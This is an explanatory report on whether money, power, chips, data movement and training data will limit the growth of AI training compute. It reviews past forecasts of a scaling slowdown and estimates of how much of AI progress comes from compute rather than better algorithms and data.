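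Commitments in 2026 have mostly contradicted the prediction. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending, and lenders arranged much of Anthropic's debt before its revenue surged. Epoch AI notes that the largest developers are now planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. In at least one case, construction has also gone faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. They expected Hyperion to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the current forecast.

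Investors still limit their risk by committing money in steps, as Anthropic's lenders do by paying only as equipment arrives. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from the expansion at Abilene as an example of how plans can change even after construction begins.

But investors could learn something about demand before each new site was finished. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, mostly from models running on chips they already had. The link between lead times and investment is therefore weaker than Edelman and Ho assumed, at least while sales are growing this fast. If sales slowed, developers would be left with capacity they had ordered years earlier. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a smaller version of this problem: developers often have to buy capacity before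 they know how many customers they will have. They risk lower profit margins if they buy too much and losing customers to competitors if they buy too little.

The next tenfold increase in capacity will be harder to achieve. Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, going from OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 19 GW would cost up to $855 billion.

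Suppliers have more reason to wait than AI developers do. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that companies making copper wire, turbines and transformers would need new factories, which at normal profit margins pay for themselves only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years. A year of rapid growth in chatbot revenue is weak evidence that demand will last that long, so suppliers may put off building the factories even when developers and their lenders want to go ahead.

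### When chips spend too long exchanging data

Even if a developer gets enough chips in time, the chips must be able to work together on a single run. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month run could become before the chips spent too much time moving data.

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with d numbers on each side takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. The chip stays busy when the matrices are large, because the arithmetic takes longer than the memory access, but it has to wait for data when they are small. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic and the memory access take equal time when d is about 900.

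Larger runs force developers to cut the matrices into smaller pieces. Because the training text should grow in proportion to the model, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs four times as many chips. But if the batch, the text that the model processes at each step, stays the same size, each step takes only twice as much arithmetic. Each chip then does half as much work per step and has to finish each step in half the time.

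Developers can divide training among chips by splitting the batch, the layers of the model or each matrix, and combining these methods reduces the total communication. Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 chips, with the batch split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways. Still, every further split adds communication or makes the pieces smaller.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's best estimate is that efficient scaling ends at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A developer can still make a training run larger by adding chips, but gets less computation from each.

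At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, adding chips stops helping at all. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this the latency wall. Latency is the minimum time that an operation or a message takes, however small it is. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the wall from the operations that have to happen one after another. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, that takes 20N/B steps. In each step, the data passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so the step lasts at least 4 × layers × latency. All the steps have to fit into the training time t, which gives:

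N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes 9 microseconds of latency, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. Each training step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so the run can include at most about 1.8 billion steps. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained has about 400 trillion parameters.

Training compute grows with the square of N, so the wall moves a long way when these assumptions change. Doubling the batch size or halving the latency raises it fourfold, and training for nine months instead of three raises it ninefold. The point where utilisation starts to fall is about as sensitive to the batch size and the length of the run. These are Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates for it under different assumptions:

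| Assumption | Compute at which utilisation falls (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network between servers of eight H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Specialised high-speed network between the servers | about 10³⁰ |
| Batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| High-speed links between all chips, and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batches grow as Bi and colleagues found in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ |

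Faster links and lower latency help most in combination, because improving only one soon leaves the other as the bottleneck. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than its memory and network speeds did. Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 chips, up from eight, with fast links, which should raise the limit, but their faster arithmetic offsets part of the gain.

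Larger batches could raise the limits much further. The software uses each batch to estimate how to adjust the parameters, and more text makes that estimate less noisy. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, more text hardly improves the estimate because it is already precise. The critical batch size grows as models get better, but researchers disagree about how fast. The last row of the table is based on a growth rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

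Sevilla and Troynikov designed a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run for 23 sites. Its batches are hundreds of times larger than those in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency calculation, so each step can last seconds instead of milliseconds. That calculation also assumes that all the chips stay synchronised, so it does not cover methods such as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo.

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of that. If training compute grew 5× a year from Astra's level, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028, or in mid-2029 at OpenAI's recent rate of 3× a year. Cost would probably stop developers before they reached the latency wall. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the size at the wall, would cost more than a trillion dollars.

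## Forecasts of when scaling must slow, and how they have fared

Since 2018, researchers have tried to calculate when cost or another limit would end the rapid growth of training compute. The early forecasts were right that growth could not continue at its pace then, but they badly underestimated how much companies would later spend.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend that OpenAI had just published. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, but the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from $10 million, a rough estimate of AlphaGo Zero's cost. At that rate, the cost would reach $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years. This was about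 the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the most a technology company might spend on one experiment. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project, and the cost would reach that level in five to six years. Much cheaper specialised hardware could add three or four years, so the trend had to end by about 2028.

The trend ended much sooner, and not because anyone had run out of money. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that it would continue for five years, which would have meant compute growing about 140,000-fold. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, compute grew only about 130-fold, based on the AlphaGo Zero figure Carey used. No training run has yet cost close to $20 billion. But Carey's ceiling for a whole company now looks low, since Alphabet expects about $200 billion of capital expenditure in 2026.

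Carey also calculated the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest experiments would have reached by early 2022 if the trend had held. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra probably passed it in September 2026.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues estimated how much compute better results would require. They collected 1,058 papers and compared models' error rates on standard tests with the compute the models used. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, compute rose with about the 9th power of performance when they counted the operations in the network, and with about the 14th power when they estimated compute from the training hardware. At the 14th power, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% takes about 100,000 times as much compute. They estimated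 that reaching 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $100 billion, which they considered prohibitive.

This extrapolation was fragile because an exponential curve fitted the data about as well and put the compute needed for the same target at 10³⁶ FLOP. Thompson and colleagues also used the prices of their time. At Grok 4's ratio of cost to compute, 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $10 billion. Nobody would spend that much for a slight improvement in labelling photographs, but companies now train large models because one model can earn money from many kinds of work. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use only about ten times as much compute as Astra's.

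In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line again and used Google's cloud prices to estimate the cost. A model on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021, and would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. They considered communication between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They did not count electricity supply as a limit and discussed energy only in a note on emissions.

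Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected, correctly, that it already had. Even large errors in their inputs hardly affected the dates, because compute was doubling every 3.4 months on that trend. They assumed about 28 million Nvidia chips went to data centers each year, whereas Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* cites shipments of 2.64 million in 2022. A tenfold error moves the date by less than a year.

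Their estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, was also good. They expected at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's later figure, although their cost estimate of $200 million was five times too high. They were wrong to expect that progress would then depend mainly on better algorithms and specialised applications, because training compute grew roughly 50-fold between GPT-4 and Astra. Lohn and Musser considered $2 billion for one model very expensive, though within a nation's means, but OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

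### Epoch AI's four constraints

In August 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated how much of each input one developer could obtain by 2030 and calculated the largest training run each amount would allow.

| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
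| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI then simulated the constraints together, assuming for example that heavy investment in chips would tend to accompany heavy investment in power. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of 2030, with power the tightest constraint and chips the next. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and the level that growth of 4× a year would reach by then. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for the cluster, which it expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

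The largest runs have followed this path so far. Growth of 4× a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 gives 9 × 10²⁶ by September 2026, and Astra used about 10²⁷. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require compute to grow about 3.5× a year from Astra's level.

Power has expanded faster than the researchers assumed. They assumed that US AI data centers would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, the AI chips running worldwide needed 18–24 GW, including cooling. If 72% of them were in the United States, US sites had 11–14 GW of IT power, which excludes cooling, or about twice the assumed level. The largest single site passed 1 GW in 2026, already reaching the low end of the range for 2030.

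The researchers expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to need about 6 GW. They assumed that chips would become 1.28× as efficient each year and that runs would triple in length. Efficiency has improved faster, at about 1.4× a year, but Astra's run was hardly longer than GPT-4's. With that efficiency trend and a length of 100 days, the run would need about 6.5 GW, so the two errors nearly cancel. Both figures are within the 4–16 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI projected a year later.

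The forecast for chip supply has also held up well. The researchers expected the number of AI chips produced to grow 30–100% a year and each chip's speed to grow 44% a year, so that the compute added each year would grow 1.9–2.9× annually. Epoch AI has since measured 2.5×. Packaging capacity, then the main bottleneck, grew about 2.2× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the 1.6× TSMC had planned. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the researchers thought one developer could gather that many only once the world had about 100 million. At present growth rates, the world stock will pass 100 million around the end of 2027.

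Epoch AI's assumption about how developers would use their chips proved wrong. It supposed that the leading company could put about 26% of all AI chips into one run, because it would own a third of them and devote 80% of those to training. OpenAI had at most 15% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and Astra's run used the equivalent of about 2%. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. A run on 26% of the chips working at the end of 2025 could have used more than ten times as many chips as Astra's did. So far, the size of the largest runs has depended more on how companies divide their chips than on how many chips exist.

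Latency has not yet limited training, since Astra's run was thousands of times smaller than the lowest estimate of the latency limit. Developers have raised money more easily than the researchers could be sure of in 2024. They suggested that investors might want to see a model like GPT-5 earn more than $20 billion in its first year. A year after GPT-5's release, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion.

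### Whether training data will run out

Data is the only one of the four constraints that isn't physical. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and the supply of text grows much more slowly than training runs do. In 2024 the largest known datasets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. Its range ran from 100 trillion for existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private text included.

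The work of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests using about 20 tokens for each parameter. A model trained on D tokens then has D/20 parameters, and the usual rule for training compute gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

With 500 trillion tokens, this comes to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Because compute grows with the square of D, moderate uncertainty about the data makes the compute estimate very uncertain. Epoch AI's final range also includes images and video. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add about 440 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. But estimates of that conversion rate range from 2 to 290 tokens, and it is unclear how much video would improve a model's reasoning.

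Text may run short earlier than this formula implies. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in spring 2025, points out that mixture-of-experts models need more text for the same compute. When each token passes through only 1/32 of the model, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about six times that of an ordinary model. Meta had measured a ratio of 40 for its Llama 3 model, so the essay uses 240. Training compute is then D²/40, where D is the number of tokens, so 500 trillion tokens support only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

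By that formula, a run of Astra's size needs 200 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers disclosed in early 2025 had 36–40 trillion. Developers can use text about five times with little loss, so 40 trillion tokens could nearly substitute for 200 trillion. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion, or 14 passes through 100 trillion tokens, and repetition helps much less after that many passes. Developers could still train a larger model on less text than is ideal, so a shortage would reduce what they gain from extra compute before it stopped them from using more.

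Developers can also have models write training data. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with computer programs that must pass tests. The developer generates many attempts and keeps the ones that pass. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take for a new model trained with ten times the compute of an existing one. If the existing model has N parameters and trained on D tokens, the new one has about 3.2N parameters and needs 3.2D tokens, so training it takes about 60ND operations. The old model has to reason at length to write text good enough for the new one, and the researchers assumed this takes ten times as much compute per token. Generating the data then takes 2N × 10 × 3.2D, or about 63ND operations. Synthetic data would therefore double the compute needed for a run, which is equivalent to about five months of growth at 5× a year.

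Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range because nobody had shown that it worked at this scale. Bengio and colleagues consider it useful in mathematics and programming, but warn that in subjects where answers are hard to check, errors can build up as models learn from other models' output.

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, but it requires suitable tasks and a way to score the attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* questions how far the method can go. In one experiment, researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the same models without that training overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

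Later results make a tight limit of this kind unlikely. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which are at research level. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems solved under 2% of them in 2024, and GPT-5 solved about 25%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026. But Astra also had a very large pre-training run, so its score doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

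### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues judge that compute, data and training methods can all keep improving exponentially until about 2030. They expect the American power supply to support training runs of around 10 GW, and they think chip makers can probably overcome their production problems. They are less sure about investment, because companies may cut spending if large models don't earn enough, which would substantially slow growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly finds continued growth feasible and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

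Bengio and colleagues give two figures for growth by 2030, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold. Both are consistent with growth of 5× a year, which comes to 125-fold over three years and 3,125-fold over five.

Bengio and colleagues also write that chip production could allow runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. This figure appears to come from Epoch AI's 2024 report, which is also the source of the estimate beside it that one company owns 10–40% of the world's AI chips. For chips alone, Epoch AI gave a range of 5,000 to 300,000 times GPT-4, with a median of about 45,000. The figure of 100,000 is within that range but does not account for limits on power and data. With all the constraints combined, Epoch AI estimated 10,000 times GPT-4. This is the better forecast of the largest feasible run, and it matches the increase that Bengio and colleagues derive from existing growth rates.

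They present four OECD scenarios in which progress in AI capabilities by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible.

### Forecasts of a slowdown between 2027 and 2030

*Slowdown After 2028* argues mainly that funding will limit the growth of training compute. OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, costing $22–28 billion. The computing power of training systems had been growing 3.55× a year, and their cost 2.35× a year. At those rates, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay treats as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would require AI to be an extraordinary commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4× a year. The 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years to repeat.

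Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One started from chip production instead of budgets and estimated growth of 1.56× a year. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, making data centers 30–60% cheaper. Someone replied that a fall in margins happens only once and would save at most about three years out of 22.

The essay was nearly right about the size of the Abilene site, which by November 2026 had enough power for about 390,000 of the chips. But OpenAI reportedly trained Astra on only 100,000, so the run used about a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the essay had considered possible. The essay's funding argument remains plausible despite two years of record spending. Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year after 2027, and a single $770 billion system would take about two thirds of that. If spending did level off, new compute would grow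 about 1.5× a year, close to the essay's figure. But training runs could grow faster for several years because they use such a small share of existing chips.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also puts a slowdown around 2030. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6× a year until the largest run uses a $200 billion cluster in 2030. Shortages of power and chips then limit investment growth to 20% a year. The researchers had first assumed $300 billion but lowered the figure because the implied power demand looked too high. Their other scenarios range from $30 billion, if AI disappoints investors, to $1 trillion, if investors expect it to automate much of the economy. Astra's cluster probably cost about $6 billion, so cluster costs would have to grow 2.3× a year to reach $200 billion by the end of 2030, which is close to the historical growth rate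 for training costs.

| Forecast | Date | Limit named | Predicted ceiling | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | July 2018 | Money | Tenfold yearly growth ends by 2022–2024, or 2028 with much cheaper hardware | It ended before money ran out, and slower growth followed |
| Thompson and colleagues | July 2020 | Money and emissions | 10²⁸ FLOP, at $100 billion, is prohibitive | Largest known run about 10²⁷; 10²⁸ would now cost about $10 billion |
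| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Cost, chips, communication | OpenAI's trend breaks by early 2025 | It had already broken, but compute kept growing about 5× a year |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Power, then chips | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 | Runs on the expected path; supply ahead of it |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Spring 2025 | Money, then text | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, then 1.4× a year | Largest known run a quarter of the size considered possible for 2026 |
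| Epoch AI | May 2025 | Power and chips | $200 billion cluster in 2030, then slower investment | Largest known run used a cluster of about $6 billion |
| Edelman and Ho | September 2025 | Construction times | Trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, not 2030 | Spending commitments have grown faster than expected |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Mainly investment | Present growth feasible until about 2030 | Too early to tell |

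Developers' own plans show no slowdown before 2028. OpenAI's next model may use four times as many chips as Astra. If Meta spent 100 days training a model on all the chips that its Hyperion site should have by January 2028, the run would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by that spring, matching growth of 5× a year from Astra. Using the whole site for one run would break with past practice, since the largest runs have usually needed only a fraction of the largest systems' capacity.

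Plans for later years are less firm. OpenAI has announced a $500 billion building programme, but large sites take about two years to build, so the construction now under way is weak evidence about 2029 and 2030. According to most of these forecasts, that is when money, power or chips will become the limit.

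## How much of AI's improvement comes from compute

A shortage of money, power or chips would slow AI only to the extent that progress depends on compute. Models also improve through algorithmic progress, in which developers find methods that reach the same performance with less compute. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

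Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since some base year. A developer with five times as much compute and methods three times as efficient therefore has 15 times the effective compute. Effective compute could still rise if training compute stopped growing, but only if methods kept improving. Researchers disagree about how fast methods improve, and even more about whether they would keep improving without more compute.

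### Separating compute from methods

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text and score on standard tests of predicting text. They then fitted an equation for the loss:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

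N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. Without the terms in t, this is essentially the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Newer models had lower loss than older ones with the same N and D, as if each parameter and each word of text counted for more every year. If methods had never improved, a and b would be zero. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, better methods alone raise effective compute at the rate a + b.

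By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3). This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. Between 2014 and 2023, that rate would compound to an efficiency gain of about 22,000×, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute is the product of the two, so on a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 58% of its growth.

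Ho and colleagues also calculated how much of the improvement between particular models came from more compute and how much from better methods. The answer depends on which change one makes first, so they averaged over every possible order. Adding up their figures for parameters and data gives these shares:

| Models compared | More compute | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
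| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Early Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all their comparisons, compute accounted for 60–95% of the gains. Its share rose over time, probably because developers began to spend much more on it. The researchers found no clear sign that methods improved more slowly after 2018.

These shares are less certain than they look. Developers adopted better methods and larger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000×, so that figure is an extrapolation. The equation also doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

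The equation also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, which can distort the result, as Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes part of their skill to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the most skilled developers use less compute than others, it overestimates algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, accepts the criticism and writes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval around the estimate of 3× a year runs from 1.5× to 64×.

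### Matching an old model or building a better one

Studies of newer models tend to find faster progress. In December 2025 Aaron Scher found the model with the least training compute at each level of a benchmark index and measured how quickly that minimum had fallen since 2023. The median rate of decline across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Scher's best guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

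This method needs few assumptions, but each trend line rests on only a handful of models. At one capability level, the slope was 30,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that over a year gives a 244-million-fold (5¹²) reduction in compute. This overstates how fast methods improved, because Grok 4 had used far more compute than the best available methods required.

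Scher measured catch-up, or how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. A developer can match an existing model through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and a developer can't use these savings to surpass the best existing model. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, similarly cautions that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. So a catch-up rate of 60× a year, even if correct, is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. It is more useful for estimating how soon a smaller company could copy them.

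*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is more directly relevant to frontier models. It introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale. The method doesn't use dates or compute to calculate the scores, so any relationship with either comes from the data. The researchers measured how much a family of similar models gains from more compute, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better software. Their main estimate is that better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 6 each year, but the estimate ranges from 2 to 50 depending on the model family.

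Estimates that agree may not support each other if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, all 3–4× a year. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one. The article attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation, which would make the agreement largely a coincidence.

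### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether there is a steady supply of new ideas that would continue whatever happened to compute, as an estimate like 3× a year suggests. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes they could not test, such as better training text, the total stayed below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

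They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. Reaching a fairly high loss took an LSTM 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. Reaching a lower loss took it 29 times as much. This is what one would expect if the two designs follow different scaling laws. If the LSTM's loss falls as C^(−p) and the Transformer's as C^(−q), with q larger than p, then:

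compute saved by the Transformer = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

The saving keeps growing as long as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything new. A study that fits performance to dates would record this growth as continuous algorithmic progress.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their estimates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and the other changes Gundlach and colleagues counted reduce it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360×, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. On this estimate, most of the measured progress would have come from these two changes and a large increase in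 compute.

The measured efficiency gain depends just as much on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern models gains about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but only a one-time factor of 2, from the mixture-of-experts design, when compared with a standard Transformer.

The estimate for 2023, though, extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used in the experiments, whose largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters. A small error in p or q changes the total considerably, and researchers have put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs. The 2024 data can't settle the matter, because versions of the equation with exponents that change over time fitted almost as well as the one Ho and colleagues chose.

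*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar results from tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by 3.5×, compared with 10–50× for the Transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute at this size but became important in much larger models. A developer without large clusters might therefore discard a good idea whose benefits don't appear in small tests.

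Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though only a few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale.

Progress can depend on large scale without depending on growth in scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. V3 nevertheless scores 133 on the ECI, and the Llama model scores 129. According to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, but DeepSeek didn't need more compute than its predecessors to benefit from them. If training compute stopped growing at today's level, developers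 could still look for ideas that work at that level, but they would lose the automatic gains from applying old ideas at larger scales.

### How much of the progress is better data

Ho doubts that changes in design alone could explain progress of 10× a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are built on similar principles. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the improvement that compute doesn't explain comes from better training text. Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, choose the mixture for the tasks they care about and add material written by other models.

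In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Over the period, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of only about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the gains were independent, so these improvements overlap as well.

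The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the result may not hold for frontier models. Poor text harms small models more because they have little capacity. Large developers also need so much text that aggressive filtering would force them to train repeatedly on what remained. Patel and Han add that better recipes mattered more for making large runs possible than for saving compute, because they keep training stable as models grow. Measuring compute savings only at a fixed small scale leaves out this benefit.

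The main estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | What it compares | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction by models from 2012 to 2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, after allowing for compute | 6× |
| Scher | Least compute that reached a given score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs from 2012 and 2023, at 2023 scale | 2.1× |
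| Patel and Han | Small models with recipes and text from 2019 and 2025 | 1.6× |

The experiments give the lowest rates partly because they leave out post-training and synthetic data. Scher's rate is the highest partly because it includes savings from copying better models. Ho's personal guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### A model in which progress follows compute

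*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what would happen if algorithmic progress itself depended on compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

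Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of methods, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute developers spend on experiments. The second equation, from growth economics, describes how experiments produce better methods. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, progress slows down, and if it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two keep pace:

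growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

From the first equation, the time horizon grows at s × (growth of C + growth of A). Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the result is:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

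Research compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates. This implies that the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If this relationship continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

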